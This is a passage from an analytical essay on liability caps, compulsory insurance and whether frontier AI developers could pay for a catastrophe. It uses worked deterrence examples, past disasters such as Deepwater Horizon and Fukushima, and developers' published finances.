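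If the insurer cannot observe how careful the firm is, the result reverses, as in Shavell's model. The firm spends nothing on safety, the insurer charges $1.6 billion, and the chance of an accident is 2%, twice what it was without insurance. Shavell's 2004 working paper, *Minimum Asset Requirements And Compulsory Liability Insurances*, adds that compulsory insurance may then be worse than requiring the firm to hold a minimum level of assets. That comparison assumes that care affects the probability of an accident. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reach different policy conclusions when care affects the size of the harm, including that it could even be best to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity.

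Even a premium that doesn't depend on how much care a firm takes can prevent some releases. A firm will not release a model worth $1 billion to it if it must pay $1.6 billion to insure the release. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, defends compulsory insurance partly on the ground that crude pricing can discourage excessive activity even if it fails to produce efficient care.

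#### Can insurers see how careful a developer is?

The nuclear industry, Trout's main precedent, offers evidence on both sides. American Nuclear Insurers, the private pool that covers American plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases premiums partly on an engineering rating from those inspections. By contrast, according to *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), regulators set the government's indemnity fee by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more carefully.

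In his first paper, Trout expects AI insurers to behave like the nuclear pool. To cover such large losses they would have to combine their capacity, so no rival could copy their safety research or lure away customers with laxer terms. In his 2025 article he is more cautious and accepts that the risk specific to each frontier developer will be very hard to price, an objection that Schwarcz and Wolff draw from the record of cyber insurance. Insurers could still make coverage conditional on specific safeguards, as cyber insurers do when they require multi-factor authentication.

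The environmental studies that Trout reviews also suggest that insurance reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse. This is moderately encouraging evidence that insurance could help prevent AI catastrophes. But frontier models are much harder to inspect than storage tanks, and insurers don't yet have enough experience pricing AI disasters to know which safeguards justify lower premiums.

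The risk would be lower if insurance started paying only after the developer's own assets ran out, a design that Trout reports Weil would prefer. In the $80 billion example, the firm would lose its own $50 billion first and the insurer would pay the next $30 billion. If the insurer could not observe the firm's care, the firm would still spend $0.2 billion on care to protect its own money, no less than it would without insurance. If the insurer could observe it, the firm would spend $0.5 billion. Trout's 2024 argument is much safer with this insurance because it no longer relies on insurers to preserve the incentive the firm already had.

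#### Can a developer buy that much insurance?

Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability coverage. For AI catastrophes, he expects the market to fail well below that, probably not far above $500 million, unless the government encourages developers to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or forces insurers into a pool. The mandate he now proposes would require about $2 billion or more.

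Even with $20 billion of insurance coverage on top of its $50 billion in assets, the firm in the example could pay only $70 billion, just short of the $75 billion at which a strictly liable firm chooses efficient care. Insurance makes more difference to a poorer firm. A developer with $15 billion in assets spends nothing on safety without insurance. With $20 billion of coverage above its assets, a cap of $35 billion and an insurer that can observe its care, it would spend $0.2 billion.

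Trout's proposal therefore has a practical conflict, because the cap has to be above the developer's assets to preserve deterrence but low enough for insurers to cover the whole liability. No cap meets both conditions for a firm with $50 billion in assets, unless the insurance covers only losses above those assets. If legislators choose a cap that insurers can cover from the first dollar, they will set it below A.

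A liability scheme like the nuclear industry's can weaken deterrence for a rich AI company even if it strengthens deterrence for a small utility. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the nuclear scheme's three layers: insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. The paper credits this structure with keeping companies accountable and recommends a comparable one for AI. But a developer with $50 billion to lose would spend nothing on safety under a $13.5 billion cap, whether the rule was strict liability or negligence.

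The government layer compensates victims, but it deters the developer only if the government charges for it. Trout proposes a compulsory fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk of uninsurable disasters. If the developer had to insure the first $60 billion of a $100 billion accident and pay a fair fee for the remaining $40 billion, it would pay for the whole expected harm and choose the efficient level of care.

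Here again, it is difficult to make the fee fall when the developer is more careful. Trout would estimate risks by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, and scoring their answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. He also recommends that the fee depend on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A fee that depended on compute alone would repeat the flaw he found in the nuclear fee, because a careless laboratory would pay the same as a careful one of equal size.

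#### Is there a point above which a higher cap buys no more care?

Trout also claims that a cap much above $200 billion would probably reduce activity without producing more care. Such a cap would not make the uninsured $50 billion firm more careful, because every cap above $50 billion affects it in the same way. The claim is therefore informative only about firms with enough assets or insurance to pay more than $200 billion.

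Whether a higher cap makes these firms more careful depends on how safety spending reduces risk. If a firm can choose among only three safety budgets, its spending stops at $0.5 billion and a higher cap adds nothing. If every $200 million halves the risk, spending keeps rising with the loss the firm faces. A firm facing a $1 trillion loss would then spend about $460 million more than one facing a $200 billion loss, and its chance of an accident would be a fifth as high. Trout offers no evidence that frontier AI resembles the first case.

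Less activity is also not necessarily harmful. If a release carries a 0.6% chance of a $1 trillion disaster even after the developer spends $0.5 billion on care, its expected cost to society is $6.5 billion. A developer fully insured up to a $200 billion cap bears only $1.7 billion of that, so it would release a model worth $2 billion even though the release does much more harm than good. Trout's better argument is that AI may bring large benefits that developers cannot charge for. That could justify some protection, but it gives no reason to set the cap at $200 billion in particular.

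Trout changed his mind in 2025 and concluded that judgment-proofness was not the main distortion in the industry, because $20 billion, his estimate of what insurers can cover, is not very large next to the assets of most of the key companies. But a firm that can comfortably pay $20 billion may still be judgment-proof for a $100 billion accident. His finding is good evidence that insurance can do little for the richest developers, but it only weakly supports the claim that liability already deters them enough.

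### Richer partners

A cap above the developer's assets can still reduce deterrence if the law also channels all liability to the developer. Suppose a cloud provider with several hundred billion dollars in assets supplies the developer, which has $50 billion, and courts would hold both strictly liable for the $100 billion accident. Without channeling, the developer pays its $50 billion and the provider pays the other $50 billion.

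Raising the safety budget from $0.2 billion to $0.5 billion cuts the chance of the accident by 0.4 percentage points, which saves the developer and the computing provider $200 million each in expected damages. The extra care costs $300 million, more than the developer alone would save. If the two companies split the cost, each pays $150 million and comes out $50 million ahead. The provider could require the larger budget as a condition of supplying computing power.

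If Congress then passes a $60 billion cap together with channeling, the provider owes nothing and has no reason to contribute. The developer goes back to spending $0.2 billion, the chance of an accident rises from 0.6% to 1%, and victims collect $50 billion instead of $100 billion. The cap alone would not have had these effects, because victims could still have collected the remainder from the provider.

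By the same arithmetic, a low cap does less damage without channeling. With a $10 billion cap on the developer, the provider would owe the other $90 billion. The extra $300 million of care would then save the provider $360 million, so the provider could profitably pay for all of it.

Both results assume that courts would hold the provider liable and that the provider can influence the developer. Shavell says that extending liability to related parties reduces risk to the degree that they have assets at stake and can control the injurer. A cloud provider that can refuse service has some control, but a small customer has very little, so excusing the customer from liability gives up almost no reduction in risk.

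Trout's defense of exclusive liability is strongest here. He argues that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and more so as models become more autonomous. Channeling also reduces litigation costs and lets insurers concentrate their capacity on one policyholder instead of spreading it among everyone a victim might sue. In the example, however, requiring insurance up to the $60 billion cap would let victims collect $10 billion more from the developer, while channeling would prevent them from collecting $50 billion from the provider. The exchange would be worthwhile only if insurers were much better than the provider at making the developer careful.

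A contract can produce a similar result without channeling. If only the developer is liable but the provider has promised to cover any damages the developer cannot pay, victims can collect the full $100 billion. A $60 billion cap on the developer's liability then reduces the provider's share from $50 billion to $10 billion, even though the cap exceeds the developer's $50 billion in assets.

### Assets that grow before the accident

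A developer decides how much care to take before it knows what it will be worth when an accident happens. Suppose the firm has $50 billion to lose today but expects to have $120 billion in three years, when a model it is now designing could cause the $100 billion accident. Under strict liability without a cap, it expects to pay for the whole harm, so it spends the efficient $0.5 billion on care. With a $60 billion cap, it spends only $0.2 billion, even though the cap would not change what it pays for an accident today.

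A cap can reduce the firm's expected loss even if its growth is uncertain. Suppose the firm is equally likely to have $20 billion or $80 billion when the accident happens. Without a cap, it loses $50 billion on average. With a $60 billion cap, it loses either $20 billion or $60 billion, an average of $40 billion. The cap has the same effect on its incentives as a $40 billion cap on a firm that is certain to have $50 billion.

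Trout's test is flawed because it compares the cap with a developer's *expected* solvency. Trout predicts that the AI startups will probably end up either very judgment-proof or not at all, so the average is a poor guide. A cap above the average still protects a firm that has become rich, which is when it could have paid the most. A fixed cap preserves deterrence only if it exceeds the most the firm might plausibly have to lose when the accident happens.

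## Could frontier developers pay for a disaster?

Most frontier developers now have far more to lose than the imaginary firm with $50 billion. Alphabet and Amazon each ended 2025 with net assets of more than $400 billion. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and raised about $105 billion more in November. A smaller lab such as France's Mistral may have a hundredth of that. Whether each developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster.

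### What past disasters cost

AI has not yet caused the kind of disaster that worries legislators. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, finds no damages above $1 billion in the incidents the leading laboratories have disclosed. Disasters from other fields therefore have to serve as comparisons.

The estimates below come from Parametrix (which models cyber losses for insurers), the White House, BP, the Japanese government, NOAA (the American weather agency), and the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers.

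| Disaster | Date | Loss | Price basis | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage | July 2024 | $5.4 billion | 2024 dollars | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft (Parametrix) |
| NotPetya cyberattack | June 2017 | $10 billion | 2017 dollars | Damage worldwide, mostly to businesses (White House) |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill | April 2010 | $65 billion | Sum of each year's dollars, to January 2018 | BP's own pre-tax costs, including clean-up, compensation and fines (BP) |
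| Fukushima nuclear accident | March 2011 | ¥21.5 trillion, about $190 billion | 2016 estimate and exchange rate | Compensation, decontamination and decommissioning (Japanese government) |
| Hurricane Katrina | August 2005 | $125 billion, or about $200 billion | 2005 dollars, or 2024 dollars | Direct damage, insured or not, with no value for lives lost (NOAA) |
| COVID-19 | From 2020 | $16 trillion | 2020 dollars | Losses in the United States alone, including lives and health (Cutler and Summers) |

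BP's figure is what one company paid, while the others are closer to H, the whole loss to society, though most leave something out. Slightly less than half of the COVID-19 estimate is lost output, and the rest is the value Cutler and Summers put on early deaths, lasting illness and mental distress. They made the estimate in October 2020 and assumed the pandemic would be largely over within a year.

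Two of the smaller disasters are the closest to what an AI system might do. NotPetya was malicious software that the Russian military aimed at Ukraine and that spread around the world. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, caused when the security company sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike had about $4 billion in cash at the time, less than the loss to the Fortune 500 alone.

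### How BP paid for Deepwater Horizon

Deepwater Horizon is the best precedent for a rich company causing a disaster. On April 20, 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico set fire to the rig, which BP was leasing from Transocean. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. A federal court later put the spill at 3.19 million barrels.

The Oil Pollution Act capped BP's liability for damages at $75 million, on top of the full cost of the clean-up. BP announced in May that it would pay all legitimate claims regardless of the cap, and in October it formally waived the cap in court. By then it had agreed with the White House to put $20 billion into a compensation fund, more than 260 times the cap.

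The waiver was less generous than it sounds because the limit does not protect a company that was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules, and in 2014 a judge found that BP had been grossly negligent. BP also needed the federal government's goodwill to keep drilling in the Gulf. It would be unwise to expect an AI developer to waive a cap without such exceptions.

BP met its costs by drawing on its assets and earnings and by spreading payments over many years. At the end of 2009 it held only about $8 billion in cash, against costs that eventually reached $65 billion. But it had net assets of about $102 billion, and its operations had brought in almost $28 billion of cash that year. It stopped paying dividends for three quarters, paid into the compensation fund in installments and, by the end of 2012, had agreed to sell about $38 billion of assets. In 2015 it settled with the federal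 government and five Gulf states for $20.8 billion, payable over as long as 18 years.

Outside insurers paid almost none of BP's costs. BP's own insurer, Jupiter, covered it only up to $700 million. But BP recovered about $5 billion from Anadarko and MOEX, its partners in the well.

BP could pay an eventual bill larger than its cash because it had time, a steady income and oil fields worth nearly as much to other companies as to BP. Comparing the bill with its cash alone would have wrongly suggested that BP was judgment-proof.

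Japanese law set no limit on the liability of Tepco, the utility that ran the Fukushima plant, but Tepco could not pay for the disaster. A year before the accident it had net assets of about ¥2.5 trillion, less than an eighth of the government's 2016 estimate of the cost. The Japanese government set up a public body to finance the compensation and in 2012 took a majority of Tepco's voting rights. BP, by contrast, paid hundreds of times its statutory liability cap.

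### What the developers have

Anthropic became the first independent laboratory to disclose its finances when its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, became public on October 26. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for* (2026), and does not appear to have published a prospectus since. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, went public in June.

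In the table, the figures for the four diversified technology companies come from audited annual accounts. Microsoft's are from June 2025, so they probably understate its current wealth. Anthropic's figures are unaudited and predate its listing. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Developer | Date | Net assets | Cash and securities | Profit or loss | Known liability insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
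| Alphabet | December 2025 | $415 billion | $127 billion | $132 billion profit in 2025 | Amount unknown |
| Amazon | December 2025 | $411 billion | $123 billion | $78 billion profit in 2025 | Amount unknown |
| Microsoft | June 2025 | $344 billion | $95 billion | $102 billion profit in the year to June 2025 | Amount unknown |
| Meta | December 2025 | $217 billion | $82 billion | $60 billion profit in 2025 | Amount unknown |
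| Anthropic | September 2026 (unaudited) | — | $131.8 billion | $104 billion loss in nine months, mostly non-cash | Amount unknown |
| OpenAI | — | Unpublished | Unpublished | Loss, with no audited figure public | Up to $300 million (unnamed sources, disputed) |
| SpaceX (xAI) | June 2026 | — | $85.7 billion raised in its listing | — | Amount unknown |
| Mistral | September 2025 | — | €1.7 billion, about $2 billion, raised in one round | — | Amount unknown |

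Net assets exclude the future profits that investors expect. Investors pay a great deal for those profits, and Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price. Net assets also include many things that nobody could quickly turn into cash for victims.

### Which assets could pay a claim

A company can easily pay damages from cash and government securities, because it can sell the securities within days at close to the listed price. Shares in other companies are nearly as dependable in normal times, but they could be worth less after an AI disaster. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price. If an Anthropic model caused a catastrophe, those stakes would lose value just when Amazon or Google might also be sued. A disaster at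 another laboratory could also lower their value, since investors would expect tighter rules for everyone.

A developer could sell its data centers and chips to pay claims, but they would raise less than their value in its accounts. The natural buyers are other AI companies, and a disaster that frightened the public or brought in new restrictions would leave them with less money and less use for the hardware. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion of cash on chips and has to sell them for $4 billion after an accident. The purchase has cut what victims could collect by $6 billion, even though it left the developer's net assets unchanged at the time.

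Leased computing power is worth even less to them. The developer doesn't own the machines, so it can't sell them, and the supplier can usually stop service if the developer stops paying. A long lease has a resale value only if the rent is below the market rate and the contract allows a transfer. Anthropic has so far relied almost entirely on leasing. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was just $482 million. He adds that Anthropic has started to buy chips for some data centers that others operate, which will turn part of its cash into hardware.

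Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are an independent laboratory's most valuable product, but they mostly do not appear on its balance sheet because accountants treat research as an expense. They would also be hard to sell after a disaster. A court or regulator might forbid anyone to run the model that caused it, security officials might object to the buyer, and rivals release better models every few months. The engineers who could make the weights useful to a buyer can also resign before the sale.

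BP's experience is a poor guide to how much an independent laboratory could raise by selling its assets. An oil field keeps producing oil under a new owner, but a laboratory's value depends much more on its people, computing contracts and customers' trust. BP is a better guide to Alphabet or Microsoft, which could pay from the profits of search advertising or office software.

### Reading Anthropic's accounts

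Most of Anthropic's nine-month loss of $104 billion was not cash the company spent, so the loss is weak evidence that it is nearly broke. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that investors such as Amazon and Google had lent it money through convertible notes, which are debt that later turns into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it would have to hand over, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. Such charges account for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion it lost in the first half of the year.

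Anthropic's operating losses were small by comparison, at $693 million in the first half, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and $567 million in the third quarter. Despite the first-half loss, its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in that period.

While the notes remain debt, noteholders can claim a share of the company's money in bankruptcy, which can leave less for victims. Once the notes become shares, their holders get nothing until every creditor has been paid in full. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, treats the notes as already converted for practical purposes. If he is right, we can learn almost nothing from the huge paper loss about what Anthropic could pay.

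At the end of June, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. (Tully gives a total of $122 billion, but the two items add up to $131.7 billion.) The total hardly changed over the summer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the November listing raised about $79.4 billion for the company. A private sale of shares to six technology companies added $26 billion, bringing the total to about $237 billion before fees and fourth-quarter spending.

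Six months earlier, Anthropic had much less money. About $65 billion of the June total came from a funding round in late May, so without that round it would have held roughly $67 billion. A $100 billion cap would have exceeded Anthropic's liquid assets in early May but been less than half of them by the end of November. A fixed cap based on the company's accounts would have become outdated while the legislature was still considering the bill.

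The money could go just as quickly. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements without fixed commitments. Anthropic can get out of some commitments easily. From 2027, for example, it can cancel its lease with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. But Tully finds that about 70% of a $630 billion group of computing contracts cannot be cancelled.

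Anthropic will receive computing power for the $895.4 billion and expects to earn revenue with it, so the whole sum should not be subtracted from its cash. But in bankruptcy, suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts and would normally rank equally with the victims. Suppose the company has $237 billion left, victims have claims of $500 billion, and suppliers have claims of $200 billion after finding other customers for their machines. Each creditor would get about 34 cents on the dollar, so victims would collect about $169 billion.

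In this example, the suppliers' claims reduce what victims collect, but Anthropic's owners lose everything with or without those claims. The contracts weaken deterrence before the accident, as the company spends its cash on computing power and has less left to lose.

### Insurance and the largest payment so far

Insurance adds little to these sums. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for less than 6% of a CrowdStrike-sized loss.

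Anthropic warns investors that no single insurer may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may not either, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list even unlikely dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not a measured forecast. But insurers' conduct supports it. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

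The largest payment any developer has agreed to make over its AI business appears to be Anthropic's copyright settlement of September 2025. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. A federal judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that Anthropic could face trial for building a library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled with authors and publishers for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance did not cover the whole amount.

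Anthropic was nevertheless able to pay. It had announced a $13 billion funding round the same week, and the $1.5 billion settlement equaled about 12% of that amount. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, the settlement is about eight days' sales.

At trial, a jury could have awarded up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, or $72 billion for 480,000 books. That was more than Anthropic had ever raised, so the company could pay the settlement but would have been judgment-proof against the maximum verdict. Authors who held out for that amount could not have collected it in full.

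The settlement is also weak evidence about accidents, because Anthropic chose to copy the books, the law set damages for each one, and the claimants were easy to identify. No court has yet made a frontier developer pay for a large physical or cyber disaster. The biggest known payment is about 2% of BP's bill, although Meta has paid more over other matters, including a $5 billion privacy penalty to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019.

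Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given some customers uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses from certain legal claims without limit. These promises can increase what Anthropic owes, but they do not give it more money to pay with. If a disaster bankrupted the company, these customers would be creditors competing with the victims for whatever assets remained.

### Trout's $20 billion test

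In December 2025, Trout asked whether each developer could pay a $20 billion liability, his estimate of the most that commercial insurance could cover. He found that most of the key companies could, but he could not yet tell whether the startups could, because their wealth depends on whether their business succeeds. Requiring a developer that can already pay $20 billion to buy insurance up to that amount does not make it less judgment-proof, because the insurance would cover only losses it could pay itself.

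On the 2026 figures, the largest startups appear to pass too.

- The four diversified companies pass easily. Even Meta, the poorest of them, has four times the sum in cash and earned three times the sum in 2025.
- Anthropic had more than six times the sum in September, before its listing. It spent less than a year going from a doubtful case to a clear pass.
- SpaceX raised more than four times the sum in June. It is spending heavily on AI, though, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that it has also agreed a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers.
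- OpenAI very probably passes, but nobody outside the company can check its accounts. Investors valued it at $852 billion this year. Even at a tenth of that price, it could raise $20 billion by selling new shares equal to about a fifth of the enlarged company.
- Mistral fails. Its 2025 funding round raised about a tenth of the sum.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks and has an obvious interest in compulsory insurance, although other organizations funded his article. But the finding on judgment-proofness weakens the simplest argument for compulsory insurance, and anyone can check the arithmetic against public accounts. His remaining arguments for a mandate deserve more suspicion because they rest on founders' overconfidence, the race for market share and each laboratory's tendency to leave safety research to the others, which are much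 harder to measure than a developer's cash.

He also recommends barring developers from meeting the mandate through a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, which would rule out an arrangement like BP's. Jupiter's $700 million was BP's own money, so it gave victims no new source of payment and gave no outsider a reason to inspect BP's wells.

### Who could pay for which disaster

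A loss the size of NotPetya or the CrowdStrike outage would not bankrupt any of the large developers with published figures, because they could pay for it from cash in a single year. Mistral's $2 billion would cover about a third of the CrowdStrike loss and a fifth of the NotPetya loss.

They could probably also pay a bill like BP's $65 billion. Each of the diversified companies has more than that in cash and securities, although paying it would leave Meta with only about $17 billion. Anthropic could pay it too. BP needed years and a large program of asset sales to raise that much, so these companies are better prepared in this respect than BP was. The comparison slightly overstates their advantage, because $65 billion in early-2010s prices would be considerably more today.

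A disaster on the scale of Fukushima or Katrina would cost between $190 billion and $200 billion, more than any diversified company's year-end cash. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have enough net assets to cover it and could borrow against their profits. Meta's net assets exceed Katrina's damage by less than 10%, so it would fall short if it had to sell its data centers cheaply. Meta is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares, according to Khaleej Times, which would widen that margin.

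Anthropic's $237 billion would cover a $200 billion loss only if the disaster came soon and the company kept earning. After paying the $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year, it would have about $167 billion plus whatever its operations brought in. If a catastrophe forced it to withdraw its models, it would lose most of that revenue and still have to pay many of its bills.

Every developer would be judgment-proof if it were held liable for a pandemic. The four diversified companies together have net assets of about $1.4 trillion, less than 9% of Cutler and Summers's estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States. If one of their models helped a terrorist start a similar outbreak, and courts held its developer liable for the whole loss, even the richest of the four could pay less than 3% of it.

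Given these balance sheets, a cap that is high for one developer can be low for another. A $60 billion cap would not reduce what the firm with $50 billion could pay, but it would reduce the most that Meta could pay from its net assets by $157 billion and the most that Anthropic could pay from its cash by $177 billion. The cap would have to exceed $415 billion to leave Alphabet's possible loss unchanged. That is more than 20 times what Trout thinks insurers can cover and about 200 times what Mistral raised in 2025.

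## Does the fear of losing the company deter more than the balance sheet suggests?

A developer's balance sheet is a fair guide to what victims could collect, but its owners can lose far more than it shows. After its listing and share sale, Anthropic had about $237 billion in cash and short-term investments and was valued at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Most of the difference is franchise value, which is what a firm is worth as a going concern beyond its net assets. It consists chiefly of the profits that investors expect the firm to make. If a disaster bankrupted Anthropic and its creditors took everything, the shareholders would lose those expected profits along with the cash.

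### What owners lose and what victims collect

Deterrence depends on how much the owners lose, which can be far more than the victims recover. Suppose a laboratory is worth $900 billion to investors, has assets that would sell separately for $150 billion, and owes $1 trillion after an accident. If the court breaks the company up, the engineers leave, the customers find other suppliers, and the victims share $150 billion. The owners lose $900 billion. Nobody receives the other $750 billion, but the fear of losing it gives the owners as much reason to take care as the fear of paying it to the victims would.

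Bankruptcy courts try to avoid this waste. In a Chapter 11 reorganization, the American procedure for rescuing a business that cannot pay its debts, the company keeps operating and creditors can take shares in it instead of cash. If the laboratory survived intact, its victims could own all of it and collect $900 billion. The original owners would lose the same amount whether or not it survived.

A judgment larger than a firm's cash doesn't necessarily bankrupt it. If the $900 billion laboratory owed $300 billion, it could sell new shares or give shares to the victims, and its owners would lose a third of their wealth. But if investors refused to put up the money and the firm broke up, the owners would lose all $900 billion and the victims would collect only $150 billion. If a $100 billion cap let the firm pay and survive, the victims would collect $100 billion, and the owners' loss would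 fall to the same amount.

A, the most that owners can lose to legal claims, is closer to the company's market value than to its net assets, though secured debt and separate subsidiaries can change both sums. A $300 billion cap could therefore protect Anthropic's owners even though it exceeds the company's cash. If an accident cut the $1.5 trillion valuation by a third before any claims, the owners would still have $1 trillion to lose in court, and the cap would protect $700 billion of it.

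### Losses that no court orders

An accident can also cost a developer money without any lawsuit. Customers may leave, staff may resign, suppliers may refuse to renew contracts, and governments may suspend a license or forbid the firm to offer the model. A liability cap does not limit the resulting fall in the company's value, R, because no court orders the firm to pay it.

If the company is worth V before the accident, it is worth V − R afterward, and claimants can take no more than that. The owners therefore lose

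R + the smallest of L, K and V − R,

where L is payable liability and K is the cap.

Suppose the laboratory worth $900 billion has an accident for which R is $300 billion and payable liability is $400 billion. The company is still worth $600 billion before it pays damages, which is enough to cover the claims, so without a cap the owners lose $700 billion. With a $20 billion cap, they lose $320 billion. The cap cuts the damages by 95% but the owners' loss by only 54%.

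The effect of the cap depends heavily on R. The table uses the same company, liability and cap, and assumes victims can collect whatever the company is still worth.

| R | Owners' loss, no cap | Owners' loss, $20 billion cap | Reduction | Victims collect, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400 billion | $20 billion | 95% | $400 billion |
| $300 billion | $700 billion | $320 billion | 54% | $400 billion |
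| $600 billion | $900 billion | $620 billion | 31% | $300 billion |
| $850 billion | $900 billion | $870 billion | 3% | $50 billion |

In the last row, the accident has already ruined the owners, so the cap hardly matters to them. But the cap still reduces the amount victims can collect from $50 billion to $20 billion.

R is probably a smaller share of a diversified technology company's value. If an Alphabet model caused a disaster, people would presumably keep using the company's search engine, and claimants could still collect from its advertising business. A low cap would therefore remove more of the deterrent for Alphabet than for a laboratory whose survival depends on the reputation of its models.

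R is also a poor substitute for damages because it depends on how customers, employees and officials react, which may have little to do with the size of the harm. Suppose the laboratory could reduce the harm from its accident from $400 billion to $200 billion. If there were no cap and courts charged it for all of the harm, the reduction would save it $200 billion. With the $20 billion cap, the reduction would save it nothing unless the smaller accident also drove away fewer customers. R can therefore preserve much of the laboratory's incentive to prevent an accident but add little incentive to limit the harm if one happens.

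Trout finds that market pressure discourages accidents that harm a firm's own customers much more than accidents that harm strangers. A business whose coding agent deletes its records will buy a different agent. But if a criminal uses the same agent to shut down a hospital, the developer's paying customers may still be satisfied with the product. The large harms that worry legislators mostly fall on strangers, so deterring them depends more on legal liability.

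Other companies may bear some of the loss too. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. Trout expects a similar reaction to a major AI accident. A developer that counts only its own R ignores the loss to its rivals, so the industry does too little to protect its shared reputation.

Lawsuits can increase R by making evidence public. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge, and Trout reports that other nuclear operators pressed them to settle. A very low cap might therefore reduce R, because victims who can win little are less likely to pay for a long case that exposes how the developer behaved.

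### The shareholders of PG&E and Tepco

Two electric utilities show what happens to owners when liabilities overwhelm a company. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main utility in northern California, faced claims from fires in October 2017 and from the Camp Fire of November 2018, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Its shares fell from about $69 before the 2017 fires to about $48 just before the Camp Fire, and to about $8 when the company announced in January 2019 that it would file for bankruptcy.

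PG&E left bankruptcy in July 2020, having agreed to pay $25.5 billion to fire victims, insurers and local governments. The old shareholders kept their shares, but the company had issued so many new ones that their stake had fallen to about a quarter. At about $9 a share, their shares had lost roughly $31 billion, or 87% of their value, since before the 2017 fires. This loss exceeded the settlements, which suggests that the fires also hurt the business in other ways, though the stock market's fall in the pandemic may explain part of the difference.

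The settlement with victims shows how franchise value can reach claimants. Individual victims were supposed to get $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in PG&E shares. The shares made them part owners of PG&E, so their compensation depended on how well the company did. When it left bankruptcy, the shares were worth a little over $4 billion instead of $6.75 billion.

Tepco's owners did even worse. Its shares closed at about ¥2,100 on the day of the earthquake in March 2011, which made the company worth about ¥3.4 trillion. By July 2012, when the Japanese government took control, the shares had fallen to about ¥120. The owners had lost about ¥3.2 trillion, even though the state kept the company out of bankruptcy. That was well above the ¥2.5 trillion of net assets that Tepco had a year before the accident, but only about 15% of the government's 2016 estimate of what the disaster cost.

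The Tepco and PG&E cases confirm that owners can lose more than the balance sheet shows, but they are much weaker evidence that this prospect makes a company careful. Tepco's engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami at Fukushima could reach 15.7 meters, but the company put off building defenses. The Camp Fire started when a worn hook broke on a PG&E transmission line that was almost a century old, and the company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Both companies had tens of billions of dollars of shareholders' money at stake and neglected dangers that they could have dealt with for far less. Because we can't observe the accidents that fear of ruin prevented at other utilities, we can't judge from these two failures how well it works in general.

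### What banks do when they have something to lose

Banks offer more systematic evidence. Deposit insurance means that most depositors get their money back if a bank fails, so they have little reason to check what the bank does with it. The owners keep the profits of a successful gamble and leave much of the loss from a failed one to the insurer, much as a judgment-proof developer leaves it to the victims. In both cases, owners of a valuable business still have a reason to be cautious, because they could lose it.

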